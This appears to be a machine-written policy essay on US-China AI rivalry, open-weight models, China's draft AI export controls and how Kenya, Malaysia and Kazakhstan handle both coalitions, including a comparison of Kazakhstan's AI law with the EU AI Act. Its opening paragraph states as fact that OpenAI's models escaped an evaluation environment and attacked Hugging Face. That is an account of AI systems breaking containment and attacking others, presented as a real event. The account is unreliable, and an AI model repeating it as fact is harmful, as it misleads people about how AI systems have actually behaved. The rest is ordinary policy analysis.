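Defenders also use open models. In July 2026, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation that had escaped its test environment. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Hugging Face used open-weight models to help fight off the attack. OpenAI, an American company, normally keeps its best models under its own control but failed to do so in this case.

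The United States also supports open release. Google publishes Gemma, Meta has published Llama, and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan promotes American open models as a global standard. As with Chinese open models, the developers have little control over how these models are used after release. CSIS notes that Chinese developers used Llama to build a potential military tool. When Sunbird AI moved from Qwen to Gemma, Google gained no more power to monitor Ugandan users than Alibaba had. Replacing Chinese open models with American ones across Africa might strengthen supplier-security norms, but it would strengthen model-safety norms only if the American models were better at refusing harmful requests and users left that safeguard in place.

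American companies also help Chinese models spread. According to Feldgoise and colleagues, China can't make enough advanced chips for its own companies, let alone for customers abroad, so foreign users often reach Chinese models through American-owned data centres that use American chips. The Commerce Department rejects any export package that contains a Chinese open-weight model, yet Amazon sells access to one.

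Feldgoise and colleagues see this as a threat to American dominance, but it also gives the US government an opportunity to improve safety by asking American hosts to apply the same classifiers to every powerful open model, whoever made it. Users who wanted no safeguards could still download the weights, but many lack suitable computers and would find the hosted version easier.

### Beijing's draft export controls

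China may soon place its own conditions on foreign use of its models. On 16 October 2026, the Commerce Ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's export control list. The proposal excludes access over the internet (AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, 2026), so it would not cut foreigners off from China's best models altogether.

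The draft would ban exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict technology for finding software vulnerabilities. It would also ban exports of the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). The first two proposals could protect people in any country from cyberattacks, while the third mainly protects the Chinese state.

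The rules would depend on how a model reaches its user. The ministry told Xinhua that installing a restricted model on a foreign user's own servers would count as an export. A company that put the model on its own overseas cloud could get automatic permission, and offering access through an app, website or other online service would need no technology export licence. A government ministry abroad that wanted to run a restricted model on its own servers would therefore face more obstacles than one willing to send its data to a Chinese company.

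Under the draft, releasing AI technology as open source would qualify for an automatic licence, and the controls would not cover technology already in the public domain, according to the ministry's answers on the news site ifeng. GLM-5.3's weights were public by then. A future model with similar hacking skills might get an automatic licence unless officials decided that it contained the banned technology for malicious code. The draft therefore seems to do little about the kind of release that worried Z.ai itself.

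The ministry also promised to ease exports for cooperation among WAICO members. This could become a mild form of conditionality, since a government might join to get a local copy of a restricted model. But the ministry has not said it would ask members to test the model or limit its use.

Public comments were due by 15 November, and companies must register exports of the listed technologies until the final rules take effect. If those rules keep the exception for open release, the developers' business plans may affect foreign users more than the controls do. The House committee believes Chinese companies have begun trying to make money from the users they attracted with free models. A company that stopped publishing its best weights and sold access online instead could monitor misuse and cut off dangerous customers. It could also read a foreign ministry's requests, unless the ministry kept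 using an older open-weight model.

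## How Kenya, Malaysia and Kazakhstan deal with both sides

Governments that can buy from both the United States and China could use the competition to get better prices, or to make suppliers accept stricter rules. Kenya, Malaysia and Kazakhstan all signed WAICO's founding agreement in July 2026, and they also use American technology or plan to. So far the competition seems to have brought them more suppliers and more investment, but not stricter rules. Kazakhstan does have a law against some harmful uses of AI, but it passed that law before either power's coalition existed, in wording close to the European Union's.

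| Date | Country | Event |
|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | Kenya | Safaricom says it will use Huawei and Nokia for 5G |
| September 2025 | Kazakhstan | The president backs China's proposal for an AI organisation |
| 17 November 2025 | Kazakhstan | The AI law is signed; it takes effect on 18 January 2026 |
| 25 June 2026 | Kazakhstan | Joins Pax Silica and signs the AI Opportunity statement |
| 16 July 2026 | All three | Sign the agreement founding WAICO |
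| 14 August 2026 | Kazakhstan | Reuters reports a draft American letter against joining both coalitions |
| November 2026 | Malaysia | The United States requires licences for advanced chips |
| 18 November 2026 | Malaysia | The White House announces an American-built government cloud |

### Kenya's mix of partners

Kenya has bought Chinese networks and cameras for years, and American companies and universities work there too. Chen and Sukhatme write in *The United States, China, and AI Competition in Africa* that Kenya and other leading African adopters of AI "mix and match". In Kenya, a tool from Penn State University researchers helps farmers diagnose diseases in cassava and other crops, and IBM's software supports reforestation. BGI, a Chinese genomics company, has spoken in Nairobi about using AI to digitise seed systems.

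Chen and Sukhatme think other developing countries should follow this example. However, the gains they describe are investment, training and research, and they give no case of an African government using one power's offer to make the other accept a stricter rule. They do recommend that governments try, especially with China, by insisting on strong data protection, local storage and explicit management of AI risks from the start of negotiations.

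Competition could also lower labour standards. OpenAI once used Kenyan workers to label descriptions of child abuse and murder for ChatGPT's safety system, so a model-safety norm that benefits users everywhere depended on work that can cause psychological harm. Chen and Sukhatme fear a race to the bottom as American companies look for cheap labour. The Kenyan government also has less bargaining power here than when it buys equipment, because Kenya competes with other poor countries for these jobs and a company that dislikes a rule on counselling or pay can move the work elsewhere.

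The American government has offered Kenya less than American companies have. In June, Munga (2026) wrote in *A Kenya Technology Prosperity Deal Could Help Washington Secure Durable AI Partnerships* that the United States still had no structured AI partnership with Africa. Munga's own proposal was a partnership with Kenya, modelled on Washington's technology agreements with Britain, Japan, South Korea and Sweden. China had already pledged $50 billion to Africa in 2024, including money for 20 digital infrastructure projects by Chinese companies.

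Kenya signed the WAICO agreement about three weeks after Munga's article appeared. It could still negotiate an agreement with the United States, and having Chinese alternatives might help it get better terms. It also has an AI partnership with Italy and India, so it doesn't depend entirely on the two largest powers. But American officials would probably bring a list of supplier-security demands, as they did in the Gulf. Unless Kenya brought demands of its own, the talks would probably be about which Chinese equipment to exclude and how much the United States would pay.

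### Malaysia's American cloud

Malaysia, like Kenya, was a founding member of WAICO, but it did not at first sign the American statement on AI Opportunity. The Times of Central Asia, citing Reuters, reported that Kazakhstan was the only founding member of WAICO that had also signed the American statement.

This did not stop the United States from offering Malaysia an AI system for its government. On 18 November 2026 the White House announced that an American consortium, which it did not name, would build Malaysia a "sovereign" cloud as part of the American export programme (Stan, 2026, *‘Whoever wins SI wins’*). Several of the technology deals from the same presidential trip were only intentions or offers, so Malaysia may wait some time for its cloud. The announcement also covered a data centre worth nearly $1 billion in Brunei, another WAICO member.

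The offer may work together with the US licence rule for advanced chips, introduced the same month. A Malaysian company now needs permission to import the chips, while an American company building the government's cloud might not. If the Malaysian government wants advanced computing quickly, it therefore has a reason to let an American company run it.

A cloud from one of the consortia selected for the export programme can't include a Chinese open-weight model, though Malaysian ministries could presumably still use Chinese models on other computers. Calling the cloud "sovereign" doesn't determine who may search the records or whether a judge has to approve. Malaysia has more power to write those rules into the contract before it signs than after its ministries have moved their files.

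### How Kazakhstan came to join both coalitions

Kazakhstan is the only country known to belong to both Pax Silica and WAICO. It first backed WAICO, then still a Chinese proposal, when President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev visited Beijing after a regional summit in Tianjin, according to Digital Watch's *Kazakhstan supports China's global AI cooperation plan*. In June 2026 the AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, signed both the Pax Silica declaration and the AI Opportunity statement in Washington, as the Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Joins the Pax Silica Initiative to Develop AI Infrastructure* (2026) records. Kazakhstan joined WAICO three weeks later. Tokayev then offered to host the organisation's first meeting and its Central Asian office, according to Akorda, the presidential website.

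Kazakhstan needs both powers because they supply different things. RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives* reports that both of Kazakhstan's national supercomputers run on Nvidia chips, and that the first was late because the country had to wait for an American export licence. Kazakhstan also gives teachers access to OpenAI's products. Two of its main Kazakh-language models are adapted from Meta's open-weight Llama, and a third, AlemLLM, came from a partnership with the Chinese company 01.AI.

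Firebird, an American data centre developer that works with Nvidia, plans the largest project, a $10 billion site with 100,000 AI chips in the coal-mining city of Ekibastuz. Construction has begun, and the minister hopes to open the first 186 megawatts in 2027.

ANKASAM, a Turkish think tank, is more sceptical of this balance. It argues that Central Asian governments have diversified their diplomacy much more than their technology, and that Chinese investment still dominates the region's digital infrastructure. This may well be true of the region's networks even if Kazakhstan's best chips are American. In the bargaining model, a rival offer helps a buyer only if the rival sells the same thing. Chinese telecom equipment and Nvidia's chips can't replace each other, so each power may keep much of its leverage over the products it supplies, even though Kazakhstan deals with both.

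### The American reaction

On 14 August, Reuters described the State Department's draft letter to 35 countries. According to Azattyq Asia's *Pax Silica или WAICO* (2026), the letter warned that the American coalition would exclude countries that also joined China's, because signing the Pax Silica declaration brought obligations. An unnamed American official said it was hard to call a country that joined both a reliable partner. The Chinese embassy in Washington told the United States to stop pressing countries to choose.

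Azattyq Asia cites a report that Paul Kapur, the American assistant secretary of state for the region, visited Kazakhstan's capital, Astana, in late August and expressed concern about the country's membership of two "mutually exclusive" initiatives. Kazakhstan's response is not known.

Kazakhstan publicly maintained its AI ties with China. Eurasianet's *US effort to pressure Central Asian states on AI development falling flat* (2026) reports that, four days after the Reuters story, the Kazakh and Chinese academies of sciences agreed to build an AI system for scientific research. Around the end of August, Tokayev told the Chinese news agency Xinhua that Kazakhstan's approach to fair access to technology was in line with China's.

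Neighbouring Uzbekistan, which belongs to WAICO but wants more American technology, was more direct. A presidential aide, Bobur Khodjaev, said the Americans had the most advanced chips and models and the Chinese had much cheaper open models. "And we would like to have access to both," he said, according to Eurasianet. He was asking for more choice and lower prices, and he didn't mention safety in the remarks Eurasianet quotes.

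The United States had still not sent the letter by 9 November, according to the newspaper commentary *Kazakhstan Turns Its Dual AI Partnerships Into Regional Security Agenda* (Alekeyev, 2026). In October, Firebird's local company signed an initial agreement with two Kazakh telecom companies to build a data centre. So Kazakhstan had not visibly lost its American chips because of the US threat.

This restraint may be because Kazakhstan has rare earths and other minerals that the United States wants, and because punishing it could push it closer to China. Wilder Alejandro Sánchez, a Washington consultant interviewed by Azattyq Asia, thinks American pressure could easily backfire. But he also thinks Kazakhstan miscalculated, because it didn't expect the United States to object to its joining both. The United States could still punish Kazakhstan later by refusing a chip licence.

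In Kazakhstan's case, as with G42, American officials' known objections were about China. Nobody has reported that they asked Kazakhstan to change how it treats its own citizens.

### A law with European wording

Tokayev signed Kazakhstan's AI law on 17 November 2025. The United States launched Pax Silica the following month, so the law can't have been a condition of joining it. WAICO also didn't exist when he signed the law. The law firm Unicase mentions the EU's 2024 AI Act when introducing the law in *Kazakhstan’s First Artificial Intelligence Law to Take Effect on 18 January 2026*, but doesn't say that Kazakhstan used it as a model.

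The wording of the Republic of Kazakhstan's *On Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests that Kazakhstan borrowed from European law. The Kazakh law bans systems that classify people "over a certain period of time based on their social behaviour", the same words used in the European ban on social scoring. Both laws also mention known and predicted personal characteristics, and both ban systems that exploit people because of their age, disability or social situation. The English version is an unofficial translation, and the translator may have borrowed European phrases. But the two lists of bans also cover many of the same subjects, and translation cannot explain that overlap.

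| Subject | EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024 | Kazakhstan's AI law |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation and exploitation of vulnerable people | Banned where it causes serious harm | Banned |
| Social scoring | Banned where it leads to unjustified treatment | Banned, except where other laws allow it |
| Detecting emotions | Banned at work and in schools, with medical and safety exceptions | Banned without consent, except where other laws allow it |
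| Live face recognition by police in public places | Banned, with listed exceptions | Not among the bans |
| What makes a system high-risk | Mainly its use, for example in hiring or policing | The consequences if it fails or stops |

Some Kazakh bans are broader than the European ones. Employers and shops in Kazakhstan need a person's consent to use software that reads emotions, whereas the EU forbids it only in certain settings. But the Kazakh parliament could pass another law allowing the police to read emotions or score citizens. The Kazakh list also has no equivalent of the European ban on live face recognition by the police, which is the rule most relevant to a safe-city system.

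The definition of risk leaves a larger gap. Under Kazakhstan's law, a system is high-risk if its "disruption or termination" could cause an emergency or serious damage. That definition suits a system that runs a power station but is a poor fit for surveillance, because a camera network that identifies protesters does harm when it works. If such a network broke down for a week, few people would be worse off, so its owner might reasonably put it in the lowest risk category. The EU lists many police uses as high-risk regardless of how reliably they work.

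High-risk status may not protect the public much. Khamidullina, a lawyer who has analysed the law, notes that it sets a stricter regime for high-risk systems. It treats the most important of them as state systems for information-security purposes. This should make those systems harder to hack, but it does not give the people in their databases any new rights.

The law does give individuals some rights, including explanations of decisions that affect them and information about the data used, but only if they are "users", which it defines as people who use a system for some task. That probably includes someone who applies for a loan through a chatbot, but not a pedestrian whom a police camera identifies. Unless a court reads the definition generously, the pedestrian would have to rely on the general law on personal data.

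Other provisions seem to be domestic in origin. One bans systems that create or distribute results prohibited by Kazakh law, which the European list doesn't generally ban. China also holds AI companies responsible for unlawful content, but Kazakhstan's government already controls what people publish and could have extended those controls to AI without a Chinese model.

Another domestic provision could influence which foreign supplier wins. Organisations that process legally restricted data with AI must use "local" systems, which they train and run on their own infrastructure without a connection to public networks. An American company that sells its best model only through its own servers would struggle to meet this rule, while an open-weight model from Meta or a Chinese developer could be adapted to comply. But under China's draft export controls, installing a restricted Chinese model on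 a Kazakh ministry's servers would count as an export, so the two governments' rules could eventually conflict.

### Can Kazakhstan enforce it?

Kazakhstan's penalties for misusing AI are small. Ulitin's *Kazakhstan Introduces Fines for Misuse of Artificial Intelligence* reports that a large company can be fined 432,500 tenge (about $930) for a first offence and 865,000 tenge (about $1,900) for a repeat. The fines apply to people and companies that fail to disclose AI-generated content, or whose use of AI harms people or produces false or discriminatory information. By comparison, the EU can fine a company up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover for breaking its labelling rules.

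An individual pays about $140 for a first offence, a larger burden for many people than $930 is for a large company. The provision on false information could also be used against critics, since officials would help decide what counts as false. A law that resembles European ones can still restrict the wrong people if the government enforcing it doesn't tolerate criticism.

The law makes one central government body responsible for both making AI policy and supervising AI. This is presumably Madiyev's ministry, which signed the first agreements with Firebird. Officials who have promised the president a $10 billion data centre may not want to investigate the company building it. Owners also classify the risk of their own systems, so the ministry would need engineers to check whether they had understated it.

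Lawyers writing for Chambers found inconsistencies between Kazakhstan's AI law, its personal data law and its Digital Code, which took effect in July 2026. Companies can exploit these inconsistencies, though parliament can correct them. The AI law has been in force for less than a year, so a lack of fines would not yet prove that the government intends to ignore it.

The government has another reason to be cautious. Alekeyev points out that Kazakhstan still has to negotiate with American companies about labelling AI content, because they own most of the widely used models. Kazakhstan's law already requires labelling, so legally the government shouldn't need to negotiate. But Kazakhstan is a small market, and a company threatened with heavy penalties might withdraw its product.

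### Did the Brussels effect reach Kazakhstan?

Kazakhstan's law contains European wording, although Europe supplies neither the chips nor the models for the country's largest AI projects. A country can therefore copy rules from a power that sells it little AI, which is evidence against the idea that countries always adopt the standards of their equipment suppliers. But this is only one law, and a government may borrow Europe's text because it is available and respectable, without any pressure from the European market.

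Cai and Guan (2026) see a larger role for pressure. In *The Differentiated Global South*, a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, they argue that the EU's act spreads through its system of risk classes and companies' need for access to the European market. Many developing countries then choose among foreign rules while short of money, technology and experienced regulators. That helps explain why a country might copy a list of bans without the institutions that make it work in Europe.

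The Brussels effect in the strict sense, which spreads EU rules through companies' products rather than through copied laws, could do more for Kazakhs than the fines in their own law. Like Kazakhstan, the EU requires labels on AI-generated content, so a company that has built a labelling system for Europe can use it in Kazakhstan at little extra cost. A Chinese developer that doesn't sell in Europe would have no such system ready. If the American models in Kazakhstan carried labels and the Chinese ones did not, that would suggest European law was the cause, because the Kazakh requirement is the same for both.

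Any international treaty Kazakhstan has ratified also overrides its law. A trade agreement with rules on data or AI could therefore override some of the protections copied from Europe, though neither coalition's founding text seems likely to do so.

### When the buyer makes the rule

In the bargaining model, competition works better when the buyer sets the standard. Suppose the buyer's own law requires every supplier to include a safeguard that lowers the value of its offer by 40. A's offer falls from 100 to 60 and its rival's from 70 to 30, so A still wins. This time the rival can't gain by dropping the safeguard, because that would break the law.

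Competition also makes it harder for a supplier to resist such a law. A sole supplier could refuse to comply and leave the government without a supplier. If there are two, the one that refuses loses the market to the other, and its home government may see that as a strategic loss. So rivalry could make it easier for buyers to insist on safeguards, even though it makes it harder for suppliers to do so.

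This works only if the suppliers are close substitutes. Kazakhstan could probably be strict about chatbots, since it can get acceptable ones from both countries, but it can't be nearly as strict with Nvidia. The government must also want the safeguard. Kazakhstan's law includes a labelling rule, which barely inconveniences the country's leaders, but not a ban on live face recognition, which would take a useful tool from their police.

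### Could such countries broker standards?

*Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) argues more ambitiously that countries between the two powers can shape the rules that both follow. Because nobody fully understands how a large AI model reaches its answers, governments have to rely on tests, audits and certificates, much as medicine regulators approve drugs on trial evidence without knowing exactly how every drug works. The United States and China also have trouble verifying each other's claims, so a third country that both trust could run the tests or translate one side's standards into terms the other accepts.

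Tran describes three strategies for such countries. They can delay commitments and keep ties with both sides, align with one side on particular issues only, or mediate between the two sides' norms. Kazakhstan has clearly used the first and has also tried the third. In Shanghai, Tokayev called for common standards for testing and certifying AI systems, according to Associated Press of Pakistan's *Kazakh President calls for AI development to promote peace and sustainable growth*. In November, Tokayev and King Abdullah II of Jordan hosted a meeting on AI security for Central Asian leaders.

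Alekeyev thinks Kazakhstan gives each power a different role, offering Beijing a presence in WAICO's institutions and Washington a place to promote American norms. Those norms include the Washington Model, a set of voluntary safety rules that Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed at the White House in September 2026. Kazakhstan can make both offers without being able to judge whether the companies keep their promises.

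Kazakhstan is difficult to treat as a broker between the United States and China. Tran's theory applies to countries with technical capacity and credible institutions, and its cases are South Korea, Singapore and India. Kazakhstan's ministry both promotes and supervises AI, so its test certificates would not reassure many foreign governments. Running a laboratory whose results both powers accept is much harder than hosting a summit, and even Singapore might find that the two powers prefer to keep their best models away from a third country's inspectors.

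Cai and Guan reach a similar view from the Chinese side. They say that developing countries have "limited but meaningful agency", and that a country's capabilities limit which rules it can choose. They estimate that Africa has about 260 data centres, less than 6 percent of the American total. They argue that it is easy to add developing countries to a list of signatories, but that real inclusion would mean these countries could evaluate models and regulate what their ministries buy. Their report came out in the month that WAICO gathered its first 37 members, and by their standard the number of members is weak evidence that the organisation has succeeded.

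They suggest that regions recognise one another's testing tools, and that contracts with foreign suppliers include clauses that prevent lock-in. Both would suit Kenya and Malaysia, which belong to regional organisations that could share the cost. If one competent laboratory in East Africa tested the models that several governments wanted to buy, Kenya would not need to hire every specialist itself. Malaysia's government would keep some bargaining power at renewal if the contract for its American cloud let it move its data and software to another company at a reasonable cost.
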